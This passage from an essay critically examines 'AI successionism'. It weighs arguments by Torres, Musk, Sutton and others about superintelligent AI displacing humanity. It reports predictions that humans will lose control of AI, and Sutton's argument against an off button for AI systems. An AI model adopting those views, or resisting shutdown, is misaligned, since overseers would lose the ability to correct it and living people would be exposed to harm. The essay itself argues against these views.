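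Samuel rejects the cosmic point of view that Faggella relies on. In her view, value is always value to someone, and "we're valuable to us". This is a good answer to anyone who thinks the universe has preferences we ought to satisfy. It is less effective against Faggella's best case, in which the successors are conscious and their lives are valuable to them. Humans and successors would then both have something to lose, and we would still have to decide how to treat both. Samuel also concedes that humans have always changed, so a humanism that only defends people as they are now is inadequate.

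The philosopher Émile Torres objects to the term "AI successionism". In *"AI Successionism" Is Dangerously Misleading*, Torres (2026) criticises Samuel and the statistician Olle Häggström, who wrote a Substack article about people who welcome humanity's end, for using it. Torres thinks the term draws attention to people who want independent machines to displace us, and away from a larger group who want to become machines themselves by uploading their minds or merging with AI. Torres argues that biological humanity disappears either way, so both groups are "pro-extinctionist" and disagree only about who should come next.

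Torres is right that these are different proposals, and Moravec combined them. But a person can want a future with uploads without wanting everyone else to die. Torres admits that many people favour what Torres calls the coexistence view, on which biological humans survive alongside posthumans, but argues that it is unrealistic because posthumans would have no use for people who consumed resources. That forecast may well be correct if competition is severe, since a ruthless competitor might take even the small share of sunlight that reaches Earth. Even so, someone who wrongly believes that coexistence will last has not approved of extinction.

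### Musk and the biological bootloader

On 5 October 2026 Musk wrote on X that spreading superintelligence to the stars would be "a great success condition for a biological bootloader". A bootloader is a small program that starts a computer and then hands control to the operating system. Musk had used the comparison to express worry in an August 2014 post, which begins "Hope we're not just the biological boot loader" and is quoted in Arena Magazine's *The Silicon Man*. In 2015 he also defended humanity against Page, who called him a "speciesist".

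Many people read the new post as endorsing the replacement of humans. *Would the Singularity Foment War?* (Torres, 2026) quotes the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, who found it terrifying that the world's richest man was "ready to replace humans with machines". IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Says Humanity Serving as Biological Bootloader for Machine Intelligence* (2026) reported more cautiously that Musk had recast his old warning while keeping his concerns about safety.

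Musk didn't say in the post what happens to the bootloader afterwards. A real one stays in the computer's memory and runs again at the next start, but it doesn't control what the computer does. Musk's remarks two weeks later suggest he had something similar in mind. In an interview with his biographer Walter Isaacson, published in Chinese translation in 虎嗅网's *马斯克谈超级智能与具身智能* (2026), he said that humans could not keep control of machines far more intelligent than themselves. He expected such machines to treat us as we treat chimpanzees in a nature reserve. He thought that training AI to seek truth and be curious would lead it to value human civilisation as an interesting product of evolution.

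So Musk seems to predict that people will lose control, and to hope that they will survive. That is less extreme than Marcus's reading, but it isn't very reassuring. Chimpanzees are endangered, and humans decide how large their reserves are. People have also experimented on chimpanzees out of curiosity. An AI that valued humanity only as an interesting specimen might be satisfied with keeping a few thousand of us alive, or with keeping good records of us.

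### What supporters say about people now alive

The obvious complaint against successionists is that they are indifferent to living people. In an interview for Jacobin's *Can Humanity Survive AI?* (2024), Sutton replied that biological extinction is "not the point", because our understanding, intelligence and consciousness can go on "without meat humans". In an essay quoted by Slashdot, he said that there is nothing sacred about human DNA and compared AI systems to children, saying that parents wouldn't want a button to turn off a child who did the wrong thing.

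People object to dying because they want to go on living and to see their children grow up. Few object for the sake of their DNA, so granting that DNA isn't sacred doesn't answer them. Telling a patient that a library will keep her diaries doesn't settle whether her doctor may let her die. One reason parents don't want an off button for a child is that a child can't kill everyone on Earth. They do restrain a child who attacks a sibling, and societies imprison dangerous adults. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio told Jacobin that Page and Sutton were "playing dice with humanity's future", and that he thought this should be a crime.

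Moravec had a better answer for anyone who believes a copied mind is the same person, because people could then join the machines instead of dying. It doesn't help people who think a copy would be somebody else, or who don't want to be copied. The biologist who sat opposite Samuel at drinks after Faggella's symposium expected only a select group to make the transition.

Supporters can also point out that most people already have little control over the future. Sutton told Patel that ordinary citizens don't decide who controls nuclear weapons and often don't control their own governments. So people would lose less political power than they might imagine, but a person with no influence over nuclear weapons still has a great deal to lose in a nuclear war.

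Sutton's most promising reply is a condition he added near the end of the interview, that change should be voluntary "rather than imposed on people". He called this very important. Under that condition, some people might choose to upload themselves or leave their property to AI systems, while others continued to live and have children as before. Hardly anyone would be wronged, even if the second group slowly became a small minority.

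But the condition is hard to reconcile with the rest of Sutton's argument. If the most intelligent systems are bound to gain power whatever anyone wants, people who refuse will be overruled. For the succession to be voluntary, someone would have to protect them, probably for a very long time, from systems more capable than any human. That protection would have to come from institutions that restrain competition or from AI systems that care about consent, and his four steps give no reason to expect either.
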